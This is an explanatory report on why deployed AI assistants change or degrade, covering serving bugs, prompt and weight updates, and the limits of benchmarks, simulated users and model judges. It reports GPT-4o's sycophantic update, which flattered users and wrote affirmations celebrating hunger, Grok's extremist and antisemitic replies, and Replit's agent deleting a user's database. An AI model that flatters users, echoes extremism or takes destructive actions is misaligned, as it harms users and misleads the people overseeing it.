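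The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and programs sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault affected how the software finds the most probable tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so its token probabilities are spread over many, and the software has to search across them. Anthropic had already discovered in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the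 mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. The software used an approximate method to find the top tokens faster, and an error in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) sometimes made this method return completely wrong results.

In the toy refund example, losing the top token would remove `lookup_order`. The remaining probabilities would increase to total 100%, raising `escalate_case` from 20% to 56%, so the assistant would pass most customers to a human for no reason. The real bug appeared only in certain models and at certain batch sizes, and it also depended on whether engineers had debugging tools on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

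Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, reported two of the faults as resolved on 9 September, five weeks after the first had begun. Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried the changes on a small group of users. It gave several reasons why these had missed the faults:

- Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a stray token might not change a test result.
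- The benchmark scores were too noisy.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about.
- The faults had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

Noise in test scores can hide a small routing error. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of a 1,000-question test right. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of those answers were wrong, the score would fall by 0.64 points on average, which is half of the test's standard error. At 16%, the same assumption gives a fall of nearly 13 points, which would be hard to miss. Either the misrouted answers were only somewhat worse, or the tests didn't go through the affected servers during those days. Anthropic published no figures on how much worse the answers were. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where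 a routing error can show up.

Some users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a weaker model at busy times. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

### ChatGPT's nonsensical replies

A fault in the serving software can also be obvious. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with gibberish, and users posted screenshots, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an update meant to improve the service. On certain GPU configurations, the kernels computed wrong results, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers for its next tokens, and the corresponding words made no sense together.

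Seven minutes after OpenAI announced an investigation, it announced that it had identified the problem, and ChatGPT was working normally the next day. Complaints about Claude began in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until the end of the month because the early reports looked like the usual mix of user feedback. Slightly worse answers are harder to recognise as a fault than gibberish because users already expect answers to vary.

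## Updates that changed how a deployed system behaved

The same question can also get a different answer because a company has changed the assistant since the customer last asked. The product usually keeps its name, so customers may not know. The developer can train the model further and swap in new weights. The operator can rewrite the system prompt, alter a default setting such as how long the model reasons, or change which parts of the conversation history the software sends with each request. Companies have published accounts of all four:

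| Product | What changed | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Weights | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April |
| Grok | System prompt | 14 May 2025 | Within hours |
| Grok | System prompt | 7 July 2025 | 16 hours later |
| Claude Code | Default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude Code | Conversation history | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Claude Code | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

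The Grok faults lasted hours and were obvious to anyone who read the replies. Claude Code ran at the lower reasoning effort for nearly five weeks and was only slightly worse on most tasks as a result.

### GPT-4 in 2023

In the months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, many users became convinced that it was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. In one test, which asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

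But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers instead. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can change how the model responds to a given prompt. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost any capability.

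Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test:

| Correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All | 84.0% | 51.1% |

About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range tested are even or end in 5, so a model could nearly match the March version's 70.4% by using the last digit alone. The score therefore does not show that the March version could tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to avoid this problem, and the revised figures fit their explanation.

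A change in behaviour can still break a product. In the same study, Chen and colleagues instructed the model to think step by step about the prime numbers. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged four. They also gave both versions 50 programming problems and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around its programs, and 70% of them passed once the marks were removed. The June version therefore wrote more working programs, but an operator whose software ran its output directly would have seen 90% of them fail.

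### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By the next day it had reached everyone using ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

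The fault arose in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores the model's replies by combining several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was that this change and others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A flattering reply can outscore an honest one even when user approval counts for less than the main signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the real weightings.

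OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test partly measured thumbs ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones, so a good result was likely whether or not the replies had improved. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

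By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it disclosed the testers' doubts and announced changes to its release process. It would test for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates. It would also allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when users' ratings were good.

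### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

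The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took until late the next day to explain them. The change had bypassed the company's code review, so better tests might not have helped. xAI said it would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and would publish Grok's prompts. In February, an employee had already changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, telling it to censor criticism of Musk and President Trump.

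The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to other code gave Grok outdated instructions, according to a statement from xAI quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled the chatbot that day, 16 hours after the update.

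xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. They blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread of extremist posts, matching the tone means sounding like an extremist. The same instruction would do little harm under a post about baseball, so a test on ordinary posts could easily have missed the problem.

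xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Its statement didn't explain why its tests had missed the fault. The controls it had promised in May covered edits to the prompt, whereas the July instructions came in through other software. A reviewer therefore needs to see the complete text that reaches the model, because the prompt file may be only part of it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

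Users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained in March and April 2026 that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes did not affect other companies' products that called the same models directly.

The first change was to Claude Code's default reasoning effort. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher default.

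The second change was to the conversation history. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. The system also caches its processing of recent prompts so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for the next message. The cache expires when a session has been idle for a while, and the system then has to process the whole history again. From 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this reprocessing by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

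A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The assistant became forgetful, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Users also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because each deletion made the cached work useless. In the experiments on long conversations, deleting a model's earlier replies often improved its answers, but here the model was partway through a job and lost the reasons for its own edits.

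The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It called these idle sessions a corner case, but they are routine for some users. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

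The third change was a new line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write a lot, so the line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss in weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, the new line lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it on 20 April. Anthropic had noted that the model's wordiness also made it better at hard problems. This may be because some of the text between tool calls was useful working, which the model reads again at the next step.

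The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the public version, test every change to the system prompt on each model separately, and release risky changes gradually.

### Why a prompt can fail on the next version

Developers usually write prompts by trial and error, adding an instruction whenever the model does something wrong. As a result, the prompt doesn't mention the things the model already does well. For example, a shop whose assistant always tells customers how long a refund takes has no reason to include that instruction, and may find out only after an update that the new version leaves this information out.

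In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. They used 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when the researchers switched between versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3, performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases, and large losses were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Between two GPT-4o versions released three months apart, replies became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

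When prompts grew longer to state more requirements, models' performance on the stated requirements fell by up to 19%. Yang and colleagues got better results with an automatic method that searched for the requirements worth stating.

A new version may also follow instructions more literally. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, whose software turns plain-language questions into database queries, replaced GPT-4-32k. The company's prompts had passed every test on that model, but the same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. For a question about a trend "over time", for example, GPT-4.1 might fail to sort the results by date because nobody had told it to. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more closely and inferred unstated rules less readily.

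Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This shows that the model could handle the tested tasks. It is weaker evidence that the new prompts suit questions outside the tests, because Tursio keeps revising its prompts until all the tests pass.

The most recent measurements come from a different task, judging how well a passage answers a search query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested different models with the same two prompts. One prompt asks directly for a grade from 0 to 3, and the other has the model check the passage against a list of questions first. The table shows how often the model's grade exactly matched a human's on one of their two datasets.

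| Update | Direct prompt | Question-list prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 52.3% |

The move to GPT-5 Mini hurt one prompt and helped the other, while the small Gemini update made little difference to either prompt. The GPT-5 Mini result shows that an operator can't tell from a model's general quality whether an existing prompt will still work.

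Averages also hide negative flips, which are answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. With the direct prompt, the move to GPT-5 Mini caused negative flips in 28.0% of judgments. The paper describes this as over a quarter of the older model's correct judgments, but its figures for different updates are consistent with each other only if 28.0% is a share of all judgments. The older model was right about 58% of the time, so nearly half of its correct judgments became wrong.

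The figure for the small Gemini update was 2.3%. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, because Yu and colleagues checked only that average scores stayed stable when they repeated their Gemini tests.

The researchers also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the reasons for the negative flips among Gemini Flash models. With the direct prompt, the most common reason was that the newer model gave too much weight to one detail. In 18.3% of the flips with the question list, the newer model reasoned correctly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Some of the mistakes Gemini 3.8 Flash classified were its own, but the researchers checked 50 of its classifications and agreed with them.

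If an operator could predict negative flips, it could send those requests to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked in small open models for warning signs such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' token probabilities. No sign worked best for every task and update. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model repaired some flips but also discarded correct answers from the new one. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of the test's 164 problems.

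### Fixed versions, gradual release and regression tests

Developers who use a model through a provider's API can often request a specific dated version, a practice called pinning. This protects them from changes to the model's weights, like the one in GPT-4 between March and June 2023, but not from changes to their own prompts and documents or from hardware and compiler faults at the provider. People who use a finished product such as ChatGPT usually get whatever version the company chooses.

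Pinning a model version only postpones the change. OpenAI gave Tripathi and colleagues a year's notice that it would shut down GPT-4-32k, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, says providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. It recommends treating the move to a new model as a full product release and retesting every prompt, because one customer's question may pass through separate prompts for safety, intent, search and the final reply.

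Returning to an older version can also cause regressions. In the relevance tests, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 caused negative flips in 6.7% of judgments with the direct prompt. Going back from 3.1 to 3 would have caused them in 21.8%. A company that rolls back to repair one fault may therefore remove improvements that customers have started to rely on.

In a gradual release, the operator gives an update to a small share of customers first and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, since a faulty update that reaches 1% of customers for a week causes only 7% as many customer-days of bad service as one that reaches everyone for a day. The evidence that gradual releases also help companies find faults is weaker, and comes from the companies' own accounts of incidents. OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. A small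 release reveals a fault only if the company measures something that the fault makes worse. The release must also last long enough for the fault to appear, which for the Claude Code history bug meant including sessions that users had left for over an hour.

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after each change and compares the results with earlier ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running one whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or a large part of the documents changes. The cases should include the product's main tasks and any past failures. The test checks for breaches such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and doesn't require the new replies to match the old ones word for word.

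Tursio's tests caught the problems with GPT-4.1. Anthropic's wider tests found the harm from the brevity instruction, but only after release. OpenAI's tests could not detect sycophancy because none of them measured it. A test also needs enough cases to detect a loss as small as 3%.

Tursio concluded that its regression tests covered the questions customers already asked but didn't show whether a new model was ready for others. So it built a second set of 110 questions, based on hundreds of real workloads. The hardest ones use more natural wording, leave steps unstated or replace words with similar ones. When a new model arrives, Tursio now runs this set first, rewrites the prompts that fail, and then reruns the older tests. If any of those fail, it adds to the new set and starts again.

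## How well test results predict behaviour in deployment

A company that reruns its tests after every update still needs to know whether the scores predict how its assistant will perform with real customers. The scores may be misleading if the answer key contains errors, the simulated user behaves unlike a real one, the model judging the replies grades them inaccurately, or the test has too few conversations. A few companies have gathered more direct evidence by measuring the same assistant both in simulation and with real customers.

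### Wrong answer keys

*τ-bench* scores an agent by comparing the final database with a stored answer, so if that answer is wrong, an agent that follows the company's policy will fail. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand. In one airline task, the stored answer had the agent issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. In a retail task, the stored answer had the agent exchange an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids.

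The instructions to the simulated user were often too vague as well, in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. One customer had to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file, and the test accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, added the missing details and ran three models three times on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
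|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. Some of the improvement may come from easier conversations as well as fairer marking, because the corrected tasks give the simulated user fuller instructions and so leave the agent fewer ambiguous requests to clarify. Real customers do say "the credit card" when they have two, and a good agent would ask which one they mean.

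Rabanser and colleagues instead exclude 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which they count as faulty, citing the same audit. The table gives averages over the 13 agents on two Princeton leaderboards, the *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks and the matching page for the remaining 26.

| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
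| Consistency of outcome | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved because wrong answer keys had made rightly confident agents look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not improve overall. One reason may be that five failures in five runs count as perfectly consistent, so a task that no agent can pass raises the consistency score. Bad answer keys therefore don't explain why agents scored so low on consistency.

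Careful checking doesn't always prevent annotation errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports many in BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, even though BIRD's makers had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review.

### Simulated users and real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as the customer in *τ-bench*'s 165 tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

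The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated users also tended to give names and order numbers before the agent asked, and they complained less when something went wrong. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

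In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those that failed all five runs with a simulated user to those that passed all five, so the average success rate in simulation was 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%, but tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time, and tasks that had passed three of five runs succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

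Chance probably explains part of the first result. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably solvable. Chance explains the second result less well. The simulated success rate over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so success on tasks selected for scoring 60% should, if anything, have been slightly higher on another attempt. However, each level had only three tasks.

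An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. The GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

An average can also hide worse service for some groups. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

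The participants in both studies were acting out instructions, so they may have caused some of the failures. If a participant forgets one of three requests in a script, the conversation will fail the database check however well the agent behaves. Real customers know what they want, but they can be less patient than paid participants.

A user's saved preferences and earlier conversations can affect a chatbot's answers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users asked the chatbots benchmark questions through their own accounts. The answers differed from those in ordinary tests, which start with no history, and varied more.

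### Model judges

The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than the participants' by 1.11 points for the agent's human-likeness and 0.83 points for willingness to use the agent again, but 0.15 points lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

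The database check also agreed poorly with people. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. As 63.6% of conversations passed, this means participants disagreed with the check on nearly half of all conversations, although the overall success rates would be similar (68% according to participants and 64% according to the check). Both can be wrong, because some of the stored answers are incorrect, and a customer may welcome a refund that the policy forbids or count a correct refusal as a failure.

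Simple percentages of agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a human and a model each pass 90% of conversations and agree on 85% of them. If they had marked at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026). At their company, the bank Nubank, human graders must first reach a minimum level of agreement with each other. An automatic method then rewrites the judge's instructions to bring the judge's marks closer to the graders'.

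Those instructions matter because the wording of marking criteria affects the scores that judges give. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab found this when they used GPT-5 Mini to grade search results. Gupta and colleagues report that well-specified criteria gave stable scores across models from different vendors, but judges that agree can still share a bias.

A judge's errors change the measured success rate in a predictable way. Say a judge passes 95% of good conversations and 20% of bad ones. If the assistant's true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

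$$0.95p + 0.20(1-p) = 0.20 + 0.75p$$

An assistant with a true rate of 80% happens to score 80%. If someone rewords the criteria and the judge passes 40% of bad conversations, the same assistant scores 84%. The judge also makes real changes look smaller. With the original criteria, a fall in the true rate from 95% to 94% lowers the score only from 91.25% to 90.5%.

### How many conversations a test needs

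Even with a perfect judge, a fall that small is hard to detect. A common standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. To compare success rates *p₁* and *p₂* at that standard, the number of independent conversations needed for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

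where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 94%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 conversations per version.

| Fall in success rate | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,150 |

With the imperfect judge described above, the last figure rises to about 23,000. Running *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks once on each version could reliably detect a fall from 95% only if the new rate were about 76% or lower. Noisy scores were one reason Anthropic's benchmarks failed to detect faults in how it served its models in 2025.

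Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them. If the new version fails 2% of tasks that the old one passed and passes 1% that the old one failed, about 2,350 tasks are enough to detect the net drop of one percentage point. Repeating a small set is less useful. Running 50 tasks 160 times each produces 8,000 conversations, but they provide little evidence about how the system will handle customer requests unlike those 50.

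A busy service with 1,000 conversations a day, split evenly between two versions, would collect 8,150 for each version in just over two weeks. A person or a model would still have to judge which conversations had succeeded.

### What companies do

Many companies don't run formal tests of this kind. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in pilot or full use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback and on trials in which real users tried different versions. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs and 52% had a model judge them, often alongside human checks.

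Several teams explained why benchmarks were rare. Two spent months collecting and labelling cases, and another had to adapt its agent so much for each client that no common test would fit. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear, such as the financial loss or delay in a patient's approval that a mistake by an agent handling insurance may cause.

In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their product, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The researchers also built a benchmark from 94 tasks that seven companies needed done. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 when run in one coding product and 53.5 in another. A company therefore can't assume that its own system will match a model's published score.

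Both surveys are small. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks. They also studied only agents in use, so they could learn little from projects that companies had abandoned.

### Assistants measured before and after release

Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between simulated and live results for Nubank's card-delivery agent. In live trials, the share of cases resolved without a human was 29 percentage points higher with a newer version than with earlier ones. The newer version's net promoter score, which reflects how likely customers are to recommend the service, was 37 points higher, but 10 points below that of expert human staff.

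This is encouraging evidence that simulation can identify better versions. But Nubank released only versions that had matched or beaten the current one in simulation, so the trials can't show whether it rejected any that customers would have preferred. Customer scores also depend on which cases the agent keeps, so a company can raise satisfaction by passing difficult cases to humans, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

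Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a case in which one simulated score was a poor guide. Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan, wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own in customer support. It retrained the model five times on its own mistakes:

| Measure | First version | Last version | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases completed correctly | 93.0% | 94.1% | Higher than either |
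| Simulated conversations with a confirmed fault | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Real customers' satisfaction, compared with GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | 0 |

On completed cases alone, the model had barely improved and was still behind GPT-5.4. But customer satisfaction had risen by 6.3 points relative to GPT-5.4, and the fault rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. A combined score, apparently a simple average of completed cases and fault-free conversations, was 96.07 for the last version and 96.10 for GPT-5.4. This score matched customer satisfaction much more closely than completed cases alone did. The evidence covers only six versions of one model at one company, too few to establish how well the combined score would predict satisfaction elsewhere.

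*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) recommends measuring how well offline tests predict live results instead of assuming that they do. Under its procedure, a company finalizes its method and records the predicted difference between two versions before the live trial begins. It then stores the prediction with the trial's result, including the uncertainty in each. After enough trials, the company can check how often its tests correctly predicted which version would do better. The paper's example predicts users' engagement, which does not always reflect whether they got a correct answer.

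### Production logs and incident collections

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of simulated users. They also include conversations in which nothing went wrong, so they can in principle give a failure rate. But they don't come with labels showing which replies were correct, and a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. In the study by Huang and colleagues, another model had to judge which of GPT-5.2's replies carried over a problem.

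Keeta inspects its live conversations around the clock. In the system that Jiang and colleagues describe, an outside model looks for failures, and a separate review has to confirm each one. The system then attributes each confirmed failure to the model, the written procedures, a tool or the surrounding software. A benchmark of the model alone would miss faults in the last three. The fault rates in the table, however, come from a similar inspection of simulated conversations.

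Incident collections gather publicly reported failures, such as Air Canada's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about bereavement fares or Replit's coding agent deleting a user's database. They can show that a failure is possible, how it happened and which safeguards were missing, and testers can turn each incident into a test case. But nobody knows how many similar conversations went well or how many failures went unreported, so these collections can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Ten videos of wrong drive-through orders could come from a thousand orders or ten million. Funny and expensive failures also get more attention than a refund that was slightly too small, and the number of reports can rise simply because more people use the product.

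Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Regulators can check this target only if they know both the number of accidents and the number of hours flown. For an AI assistant, the equivalent of hours flown is the amount of use, which the operator knows but the public usually doesn't.

### Do tests overstate or understate reliability?

The main reason to think that tests overstate reliability is that their conditions are easier than those in deployment. Simulated users are polite and forthcoming, test databases are up to date, and tasks usually have a solution. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues supports this directly, since the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulated users than with people.

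A benchmark score can also understate how well a deployed system works. Errors in the answer key lower scores, and companies usually give agents narrower jobs than benchmarks do. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had their agents follow a predefined workflow. In their survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened. About half served the company's own employees, who can often spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

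Checks can raise an agent's success rate considerably, but the effect varies by model. Cuadron and colleagues had agents ask the customer to confirm every change to the database, reminded the agents of the relevant rules just before each change, and trimmed the conversation history. On the corrected airline tasks, this raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2%, but GPT-5's only from 78.9% to 82.0%. On the corrected retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the checks. A simulated user answered the confirmation requests, which real customers may read less carefully.

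Both cases can be right because they concern different rates. An agent may make errors more often with real people than in the test, while reviewers catch enough of them that fewer reach customers than the test score implies. If the agent gets 10% of requests wrong and reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors, 2% of requests end badly for customers. A chatbot that answers customers directly has no reviewer, so the first case is more relevant to it.

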